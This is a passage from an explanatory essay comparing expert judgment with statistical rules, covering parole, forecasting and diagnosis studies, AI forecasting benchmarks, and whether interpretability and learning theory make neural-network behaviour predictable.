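The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted, such as a threat to a victim. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges stressed mental health, drug use and money. All this evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 62 judges.

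People can also do well when they can notice that the rule has gone wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault caused a tool to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score did not fit the facts. This is close to a broken-leg case, except that the decisive fact concerns the rule's own inputs.

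Overrides seem to help when the expert knows a specific, relevant fact that the rule has missed or got wrong, and that fact is strong enough to justify a large change. They tend to do harm when the expert reweights facts the rule already uses, reacts to a vivid recent case or gives in to hope. The size of an adjustment is a useful sign of its quality only because forecasters need a good reason to risk a large one. If a company announced that it would accept only large adjustments, some forecasters would probably make larger ones without having better reasons.

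It is better to ask people why they want to override the rule. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record why they adjusted forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Deciding which people may override the rule is harder than deciding which reasons to accept. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably tell which individual judges were better than the algorithm.

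## Where does the finding stop applying?

The managers and judges in these studies had a rule to override, but rules can be built only for certain kinds of question. Recht reads Meehl's result as a claim about problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Predictions must also be scored by their average over many cases, and the future must resemble the past. Where these conditions fail, a rule may do badly or be impossible to build, but experts won't necessarily do well either.

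### Outcomes, data and averages

An actuarial rule can't answer open-ended questions, because it relies on counting how often each outcome on a list occurs. A parole board has such a list, since it wants to know which of two things will happen. But a doctor whose patient has an unexplained fever may have hundreds of diagnoses to consider, and a therapist deciding what to say next has no list of options. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for questions like these. A hospital can sometimes ask a narrower question instead, such as whether the patient needs to stay overnight, but the answer won't tell the doctor what is wrong.

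Actuarial prediction needs machine-readable data, but Grove and Meehl point out that people can code anything they can write down. A clerk could, for example, go through the notes on a young offender and count the words that mean "aggressive". The difficulty comes when an expert notices something that nobody has recorded. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers identified a range of signs by asking the nurses about particular incidents, and until then no statistician could have put these signs into a rule. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

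Average scores are a poor measure of forecasts when one rare outcome matters far more than the rest. Suppose analysts forecast whether each of 100 crises will lead to war, and one does. An analyst who says 0 per cent every time gets a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. Another correctly narrows the danger to ten crises, gives each of those a 10 per cent chance and the rest 0, and scores 0.009. The scores are almost the same, although only the second analyst has given the government any warning.

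If people can agree on how much more heavily to penalise missed wars, the government could change the score and a statistician could then design a rule for it. Recht is more concerned about decisions where a family doctor or trial judge considers benefits to the person that no score includes.

### Rules that go out of date

Recht's greatest practical worry is that populations change faster than anyone updates the rules. Technology companies call the resulting loss of accuracy "staleness" and constantly retrain their prediction systems to prevent it. According to Recht, medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. He supports this with a study of the recommendations in clinical guidelines, which is only indirect evidence about risk scores.

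Grove and Meehl had answered a version of this objection in 1996. They knew of no general finding about how many years a formula lasts, and they recommended checking formulas periodically. But they thought the critics were applying a double standard, because a changing world also makes an expert's experience out of date. A clinician who learned from patients 20 years ago is still using the weights learned then, and can't easily inspect or correct them.

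They give a similar reply to clinics that distrust a formula developed elsewhere. If the formula was 20 per cent more accurate than clinicians in several studies and loses half of that advantage in a new clinic, it is still more accurate than they are. The clinic's own staff probably trained elsewhere too. A supervised clerk can also check the formula cheaply by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

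One defence of actuarial rules is that equal weights do well in many different populations. This supports a rule's rankings better than its probabilities. Suppose a new supervision programme halves the rate of parole violation in every row of Burgess's table. The table would still rank the men correctly, but it would assign a 34 per cent risk to men whose real risk is now 17 per cent. A board that released only men with a risk below 25 per cent would keep them in prison by mistake.

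Experts have an advantage when a change is sudden and they know about it. A parole officer who hears about a new programme can lower every forecast of reoffending the same day, while a statistician has to wait for outcomes before correcting the table. The programme is like a broken leg that affects every case, but nobody yet knows how large the effect will be. Grove and Meehl accept that a major change, such as a new law on probation, calls for new studies and an updated rule. Recht adds that if the new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary has a basis for predicting them.

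### World politics

Forecasts of world politics often fail to meet several of these conditions. Mellers and colleagues contrast the intelligence analyst with the psychiatrist, who can draw on data from thousands of patients. An analyst who wants to predict how the Syrian civil war will affect neighbouring countries has only one Syrian civil war to study. There are fewer past civil wars than patients with a given illness, and the wars differ more from one another.

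The reference class is just as hard to choose. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a precedent for Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, but the circumstances are very different. Even the outcome can be unclear. In 2023 analysts were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as an end to hostilities. Mellers and colleagues conclude that people should keep making most of these forecasts, with algorithms to help them.

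An earlier study by one of the team, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is much less favourable to human forecasters. Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise it in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75, between 1.75 and 3.25, or above 3.25 per cent. The experts divided ten points among the three by how likely they thought each was. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see what happened.

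The average expert was only slightly more accurate than someone who gave all three outcomes an equal chance, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, about 15 per cent of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened anyway.

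Tetlock's experts did better than popular accounts often suggest. Collins points out that they clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were dreadful. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were hard and left out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, which experts would have rejected easily. This is a fair objection to comparing the experts with random guessing, but easy questions would not have helped them catch up with the extrapolation rule, which would have got those questions right too.

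Tetlock found that experts who drew on many sources and often changed their minds, whom he called "foxes", were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. The foxes sometimes narrowly beat the extrapolation rule. However, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as good as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' more extreme mistakes cancelled out.

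Thinking about a case in more detail could make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and then asked them to assign probabilities to more detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and the economy. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among the foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

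Tetlock's results and the argument of Mellers and colleagues are fairly easy to reconcile. A rule that predicts more of the same works well for inflation or a government's hold on power, because the recent past is a good guide to both. Before a war starts, the same rule can only predict that there will be no war, which is usually right but useless for deciding which crisis to worry about.

The later evidence for human forecasters comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won in all four years with forecasts from volunteers. The tournament showed that people can get better at forecasting. An online training course made forecasters 6 to 11 per cent more accurate each year, and people who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone. But the team had no statistical models or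 model forecasts for most of the questions, so its victories do not show that people beat models.

Algorithms then combined the volunteers' answers, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Training, teamwork and grouping the best 2 per cent of forecasters together all improved the forecasts, and more than half of the total improvement came from reducing random variation. For questions that did have a data series, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019, another team combined people's forecasts with a model's and did better than people alone.

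Even the best forecasters can't predict very far ahead. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that the top forecasters, called superforecasters, were about as accurate 400 days before an event as ordinary forecasters were at 80 days. He also said that it is very hard to do much better than chance on questions about five years ahead, and that people who manage it do no better than simple extrapolation.

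### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments. They expected to disagree about expertise but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The first is a regular environment, with stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. Kahneman and Klein call this "high validity", a term they use for the environment and not for the accuracy of forecasts. The second is long practice with quick, clear feedback.

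Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, so a commander who has seen many fires can learn to recognize the signs. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice, but any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

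The conditions apply to tasks, not whole professions. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. Experts often don't notice when they have moved from a task they judge well to one they judge badly, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

This helps explain which experts lost to rules in Meehl's studies. Kahneman and Klein argue that rules have a clear advantage when cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect weak cues and a formula applies them consistently. Rules also do better in almost perfectly predictable settings, such as the running of automatic trains at airports, where the main danger is a lapse of attention. People usually learn to use good cues when feedback is quick.

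Kahneman and Klein say that building a rule has strict requirements, including a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Long-range political forecasting often lacks all of these, as well as the prompt feedback that experts need. If a rule fails, that is therefore no reason to trust an expert instead, because the same features of a problem can make both fail.

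In Tetlock's results, the extrapolation rule and the statistical models did better than chance, so the outcomes were at least partly predictable. This contradicts Kahneman and Klein's claim that long-term political forecasts are, to a good approximation, made in a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, also found some expert skill over much longer periods. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the result is tentative. It makes sense, though, that specialist knowledge would help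 more with nuclear weapons, because they take years of visible preparation.

### How AI has moved the boundary

When Meehl wrote, somebody had to turn each case into numbers before a rule could use it. Language models can now read the notes directly, and some AI systems also choose what information to collect. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared one such system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

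These were open-ended diagnoses, and nobody had prepared the data, so the system succeeded at a kind of task that Meehl left to clinicians. The very hard cases probably exaggerate its advantage in ordinary practice, because generalists seldom see such diseases and have little chance to learn them. The emergency cases are a better guide, but in a simulation nobody has to notice that a patient looks ill, as the newborn unit's nurses did.

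Recht regards today's AI as the modern form of actuarial prediction. However, a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, in which case it is not strictly a mechanical rule. It can then be inconsistent in the same way as a clinician, although averaging several of its answers reduces the problem.

AI systems have also started to compete with people at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores forecasts by language models and people and adjusts for how hard the questions were. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Models have become much stronger since then, so the gap may already have closed. But ForecastBench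 began only in 2024, so it will be years before it can compare people and models on forecasts made five years ahead. Tetlock found that people do no better than simple extrapolation at that range.

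## Why did psychologists' theories of the individual not improve their predictions?

With enough feedback, experts can learn to recognise patterns that they can't explain, as the nurses in the newborn unit did. Many clinical psychologists claimed a further advantage over statistical rules. They thought they could work out why a patient behaved as he did and deduce what he would do next, even in a situation he had never faced. Grove and Meehl call such an explanation a "mini theory" of the patient. For example, a therapist might conclude that a man keeps leaving jobs because he transfers his resentment of his domineering father to his bosses. The therapist would then predict that he will leave his next job too if the manager is strict.

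The actuarial rule's average lead over clinicians was larger in the studies with interviews, where theories of the individual should have helped clinicians most, since interviews supply much of the material for them. Perhaps clinicians seldom derived their predictions from a theory. Grove and Meehl assume that most of them, unlike Freud, weighed the facts in their heads, which an equation does better. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, points out that simple linear equations can usually reproduce clinicians' judgments, and that people often have trouble seeing patterns among even two or three variables. The equations' success doesn't prove that clinicians merely weighed the facts, because a linear equation can approximate a judgment reached in a more complicated way.

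### Three conditions for predicting from a theory

Predicting from a causal theory can work, as it does when astronomers predict eclipses. Grove and Meehl say that it requires a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to the variables in the theory's equations, and instruments that measure those variables accurately. The same requirements apply to any causal prediction, including one about a patient or a neural network. Grove and Meehl think no social science meets any of these conditions.

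Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, describes how poorly supported psychological theories were. In the 1930s and 1940s, journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", which was supposed to explain everything from mental illness to politics. Nobody refuted the idea, but by the 1970s some textbooks did not mention it. In the 1960s, psychologists tried to explain why groups take greater risks than individuals, but a reviewer of 196 papers concluded that the findings cast doubt on whether groups do. Meehl (1990) still thought that psychologists usually lost interest in theories rather than disproving them.

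The theories were also incomplete. Meehl imagines a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with social class among schoolchildren in Duluth, Minnesota, but only 0.34 among Mexican-American pupils in Tucson, Arizona. No theory was detailed enough for psychologists to tell whether they should expect such a drop.

The second condition fails because many of the events that shape a person leave no record. Meehl's example is a seven-year-old who innocently tells an off-colour joke at dinner. The father's expression and tone of voice may affect the child for years, but nobody writes them down, and the patient may not recall them even after 500 hours of psychoanalysis.

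Small events like this can matter a great deal if their effects grow over time. In the studies Meehl knew of, when one identical twin had schizophrenia, the other had it only slightly more than half the time. Researchers had looked for systematic differences between the sick twins and the healthy ones, such as birth order or a severe childhood illness, and found very little. Meehl suggests that much of the difference came from chance events, such as whether a girlfriend agreed to go out on a certain evening.

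Meehl says that psychologists' measures of personality usually had validities somewhat below 0.40. If a clinician used a test with a validity of 0.40 to judge whether patients were above or below average on a trait, about 63 per cent of the judgments would be right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Errors of this size also make it hard to test a theory about how two traits are related. If two tests each have a validity of 0.40 and correlate 0.40 with each other, the traits themselves may still be unrelated, because people who tend to agree with any statement, for instance, might score high on both tests.

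The broken leg meets all three conditions, unlike the staff's reading of Jones's personality. So a little causal knowledge can beat a rule, even without a complete theory of the person, if that knowledge covers everything that matters to the forecast.

### Events that nobody can foresee

Even with a good theory of a patient, a clinician can't know what will happen to the patient after the forecast. The patient may lose his job, fall ill or fall in love, and a clinician who reasons from a causal theory has to assume something about each of these events. Using an actuarial rule doesn't require these assumptions, because the rule is based on the recorded outcomes of earlier patients, which similar events had already affected.

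Suppose 100 patients leave hospital. Of the 80 who keep their jobs, 64 stay well, and of the 20 who lose their jobs, 6 stay well. A statistician who knows nothing about the jobs will give the next patient a 70 per cent chance of staying well, which is correct for the group. A clinician may understand perfectly how much work matters to these patients, but if he assumes this one will keep his job, he will say 80 per cent. To correct the forecast, he needs to know how often patients lose their jobs, the kind of frequency he hoped to do without. He also needs to know the frequency of divorce, illness and everything else that could make a difference.

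The rule can't predict which patients will lose their jobs, so these events still limit its accuracy. Grove and Meehl say that such events are why a rule's correlation with the outcome may be 0.75 instead of 0.95. But the rule gives them the right weight on average, as long as they stay about as common. If a recession doubles the number of patients who lose their jobs, only 60 of the next 100 will stay well, but the rule will still predict 70. A clinician can adjust at once, like the parole officer who hears about a new programme.

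### Chains of inference

Causal theories often reach a prediction in several steps. The forecast that the man will leave his next job requires that he resented his father, that he still does, that he transfers the feeling to his bosses, that the new manager will be strict, and that he will react by leaving rather than complaining. If the therapist is 80 per cent sure of each step and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

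The man might also leave for some other reason. If he has a 30 per cent chance of leaving when at least one step is wrong, his total chance of leaving is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or 53 per cent. A therapist who felt about as sure of the whole story as of each step would say 80 per cent. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when the probabilities they gave to the detailed scenarios for Canada added up to far more than 1.

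Some arguments with many parts are stronger than this. If one step makes the next more likely, the whole chain is more probable than the product of the steps' separate probabilities. Separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion can also make it more certain. Meehl gives the example of Bruno Hauptmann, whom a jury convicted of kidnapping the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. Almost none of the evidence was quantitative, but Meehl thought that anyone who read the trial transcript would find Hauptmann guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

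### Tests that a theory can hardly fail

Meehl argued in 1978 that psychological theories were weak partly because of how psychologists tested them. They typically checked only whether two groups differed. If a theory implied that first-born children are shyer than their younger siblings, a researcher would compare the averages and look for a statistically significant difference, meaning one that would seldom arise by chance if the groups were really the same.

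Meehl objects that two groups of people are practically never exactly the same, because so many causes affect any trait. Whether a study detects the difference therefore depends largely on how many people take part. Suppose first-born and younger children differ in shyness by 0.05 standard deviations, for reasons that have nothing to do with the theory. A study with 100 children in each group would find a significant difference about 6 per cent of the time, and one with 10,000 in each group about 94 per cent of the time.

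A worthless theory has an even chance of predicting the right direction, so by Bayes' theorem a correct prediction of direction can at most double the odds that a theory is true rather than worthless.

Meehl compares such tests with a theory of climate that predicts rain sometime next April. Nobody would be impressed if it did rain, or if the theory correctly predicted that April would be wetter than May. If it correctly predicted rain on exactly seven days, people might still put that down to luck. But if it correctly named the seven days, they would start to take it seriously, since there are about two million ways to choose 7 days out of 30. Correctly predicting how many inches would fall on each day would be more impressive still. Meehl took this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns credit by surviving tests it could easily have failed.

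In physics, better measurement makes a theory's tests harder to pass, because the theory predicts a number and a more precise instrument exposes smaller errors. In psychology, it usually makes them easier to pass, because the theory predicts only a difference of some kind, which better measurement helps researchers detect.

Psychologists could also explain away failures. Meehl imagines a study of how social fear affects visual perception, in which an attractive but hostile research assistant is supposed to frighten teenage boys whom a questionnaire has identified as shy. If the boys' perception doesn't change, the theory may be wrong, or the questionnaire may not have picked out shy boys, or the assistant may not have frightened them. Physicists have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they can usually test their equipment separately.

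A theory that predicts only a difference between groups is of little use for forecasting what one person will do. Even if anxious patients recover less often than calm ones, a clinician can't infer from this whether an anxious patient has a 70 or a 40 per cent chance of recovery.

### The first atomic bomb

The physicists who expected the first atomic bomb to explode had no results from earlier bombs to go by, but they met all three conditions for predicting from a theory. They had a well-supported theory of nuclear fission, knew which quantities mattered, such as how many neutrons a splitting atom releases, and could measure those quantities in the laboratory. The bomb's designers also controlled the conditions inside it, so unforeseen events had much less effect on the outcome than they have on a patient's life.

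Physical theories had also passed risky numerical tests. Meehl notes that scientists have about a dozen independent ways to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and that the results agree closely. When theory and measurement are this good, a forecast can depend on many steps and still be reliable. If five independent steps are each 99 per cent certain, there is a 95 per cent chance that all are right.

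### Is a feeling of understanding evidence?

A clinician with a convincing explanation of a patient may feel sure of the prediction that follows from it. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling comes partly from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. When later asked to recall their answers, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 per cent showed hindsight bias.

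*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research, suggests that people may think an outcome was likely beforehand because it is easy to understand afterwards. They also tend to settle on one explanation and neglect other reasonable ones. Once a man has left his job, his therapist can easily find a reason in his childhood. But the therapist seldom hears about men with similar childhoods who stayed in their jobs.

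Trout takes an example from Dawes about plane crashes. Investigators can often explain a crash by a tired crew, bad weather and a misunderstood message, but these things are common on flights that land safely. Suppose every crash involved all three, one flight in 1,000 had all three, and one flight in a million crashed. Then 999 out of 1,000 flights with all three would still land safely. So the explanation of each crash could be correct and still be almost useless for predicting the next one.

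Trout's other explanation for the feeling is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment, people answered questions about causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. The experiment tested factual knowledge, and Trout assumes that people are just as overconfident about explanations. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* gives this assumption some support by arguing that even scientists sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.

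Trout accepts that a feeling of understanding sometimes accompanies a true theory. Darwin found natural selection satisfying, but Ptolemy was equally sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, conclude that the feeling does not show that a person has knowledge of the world. This may be slightly too strong, because clinicians' confidence does correlate weakly with their accuracy (about 0.15). But a record of past predictions is much better evidence.

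Predictions can also be accurate without much understanding. Bishop and Trout describe an equation that predicts the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux wines from the age of the vintage and the weather where the grapes grew. It accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in price, although it contains no theory of how wine matures or why people like it.

### Understanding and treating patients

Some clinicians replied that their job was to change patients' behavior, so it did not matter whether they could predict it. Grove and Meehl answered that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will do more good than the alternatives, including doing nothing.

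They are right, but an ordinary actuarial rule may not supply the prediction that a clinician needs. Suppose a hospital gives intensive treatment mostly to severely ill patients:

| Patients | Recovered with intensive treatment | Recovered with ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| All | 58 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

A rule based only on treatment would correctly predict that patients in intensive treatment recover less often. But both severely and mildly ill patients did better with it, so the lower recovery rate does not mean that the treatment does harm. The hospital needs causal knowledge to predict a treatment's effect, but it does not need a theory of each patient. It can get that knowledge from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Grove and Meehl give the example of a doctor who prescribes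 penicillin for a sore throat because studies show that it works better on average than another drug.

Other clinicians said they wanted to understand patients, not predict what they would do. Grove and Meehl call this an immoral argument when taxpayers, patients or insurers are paying for a decision. They accept that a historian may reasonably want to know how the First World War began without looking for general laws. But the historian still relies on rough generalisations, such as that people usually do what they think will achieve their goals. A theory of a single patient also depends on general claims about people, and those claims need evidence.

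Meehl nevertheless came to think that theory was useful in prediction. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (Lilienfeld and Waller, 2005) describes how he argued in 1945 that psychologists should choose personality test questions purely by whether the answers distinguished patients from other people. By 1972 he thought a question should also make theoretical sense, although data should still decide whether it worked. This fits Dawes's view that experts are better at choosing cues than at combining them.

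Meehl also practised psychoanalytic therapy, and he expected that much of Freud's theory would survive once psychologists could test it properly. He admitted that his confidence went far beyond the public evidence and compared it to a bet on a future horse race.

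## Does knowledge of how neural networks work meet the conditions that psychology failed?

Psychologists lacked all three things that Grove and Meehl thought causal prediction requires: a fairly complete theory, access to its variables and accurate instruments. AI researchers start from a much better position, because people build the systems they study. A neural network is a very long series of simple calculations. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output called its activation. A language model uses these calculations to turn a text into a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Training, rather than the developers, sets the weights. It starts from random values and changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data.

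### Access to the variables

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a network's design, its training data and the rule for updating its weights are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and activation. Nobody wrote down how the father in Meehl's example reacted to his child's joke at dinner, but a developer can log every example a network receives and train another copy without one of them.

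Researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly, as long as they fix the random numbers and the computer does its arithmetic in the same order. They can make as many "twins" as they have the computing power to train. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks, 15 for each combination of settings. Each set of 15 differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, but these differences were sometimes enough to make them learn different rules. Chance may have mattered as much to Meehl's identical twins, but here the researchers could record the random choices and repeat them.

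Simon and colleagues say the difficulty is complexity. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and a theory that follows each one seems all but hopeless. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) similarly says that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. Access to the weights is also unequal, because the companies with the strongest models do not share them.

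### Probes, autoencoders and circuits

A useful theory of a language model would include variables such as whether the model has classified a request as dangerous. No single weight encodes this, so researchers need tools to detect it in the activations.

The simplest instrument is a probe. A researcher might run 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests through a model, record the activations at one stage, and fit a linear equation that separates the two groups. The probe is an actuarial rule with activations as its cues, and it needs cross-validation like any other. If the harmful requests in the sample were shorter, the probe may have learned to detect length instead of harm. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the relevant activations or switch them off (ablation) and see whether the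 output changes.

Probes find only what researchers already know to look for. Researchers who wanted a more complete inventory first studied single neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying each neuron's activation by its number in the first pattern and adding the results gives 1 if the first concept is present and −0.5 if either of the others is. The network can tell the concepts apart if only one occurs at a time and it ignores negative totals.

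A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It approximates the list of activations, x, as a sum of fixed patterns called features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Here each d is a feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and large values of f, so most features are absent from any one text. In 2023, researchers used this method to break down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

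Li and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and that a feature that controls a model's behaviour on one kind of text may not do so on another. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using autoencoders on practical tasks, and gave autoencoders lower priority.

Circuit tracing finds features and then works out how they act on one another to produce an output (Anthropic, 2025). If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a trace might show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for capital cities make "Austin" more likely. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* warns that some of what researchers see may come from the tools rather than the model. In early 2025, it took a few hours of human work to understand the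 circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

An ambitious alternative is to read the weights directly, as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this can go wrong. Features share a limited number of channels between layers, so the weights can imply a strong connection between two features that never occur together. A researcher might mistake this connection for part of the program when it does nothing useful or even makes the model worse.

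### Are single neurons interpretable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, his new explanation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it detects a V shape common to both.

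Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that come to detect new things by association during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

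The figure of 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count, as Cammarata acknowledges. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly avoid this problem by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It does the same job each time, making the word "John" more likely, because the answers are John the Ripper and the apostle John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that computations involve about as few neurons as autoencoder features, so autoencoders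 may offer less of an advantage than researchers had assumed.

Critics doubt that this makes whole models understandable. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone could label most of the neurons in a model without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

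An answer involves many neurons, and the number grows as models get larger. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 per cent of the activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same limit on lost accuracy. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 38 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, but the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also found that the model Tigges and colleagues had studied needs 12 per cent of its active neurons, not 8, when the count includes a part of the network they had left untouched.

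On balance, the 2026 work makes it likely that most neurons do something people can describe. This is better than most personality tests achieved, but it only improves how well we can measure the parts, and a forecast also requires a theory of how they combine.

### What learning theory predicts

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It already makes some exact predictions. For example, suppose a loss depends on a single weight w and equals ½sw², where s measures how sharply the loss curves. Each training step subtracts the slope, sw, times the learning rate η, so the new weight is (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots zero by more at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, a weight of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in size.

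This simple theory is half right for real networks. When researchers use the whole dataset at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η, the theory's limit, but it then stays there and training continues to reduce the loss. Anyone relying on the simple theory would have wrongly forecast a breakdown. Later work explains that the overshooting itself prevents one by pushing the weights towards regions where the loss is less sharply curved.

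Theory has also solved a practical problem in choosing the learning rate. The best rate normally changes with the size of the network, so a developer might need expensive trial runs of a large model to find it. A method derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks keeps the best rate nearly constant across sizes, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

The most famous regularity, that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power or weights, came from observation. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict how steep the curve will be across realistic settings. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made a start for models limited by their amount of training data. They measure two properties of a body of text: how quickly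 the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the preceding text gets longer. Their formula predicts the steepness of the curve from these measurements, with no adjustable parameters. Its predictions closely matched the results for models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA, trained from scratch on two collections of text.

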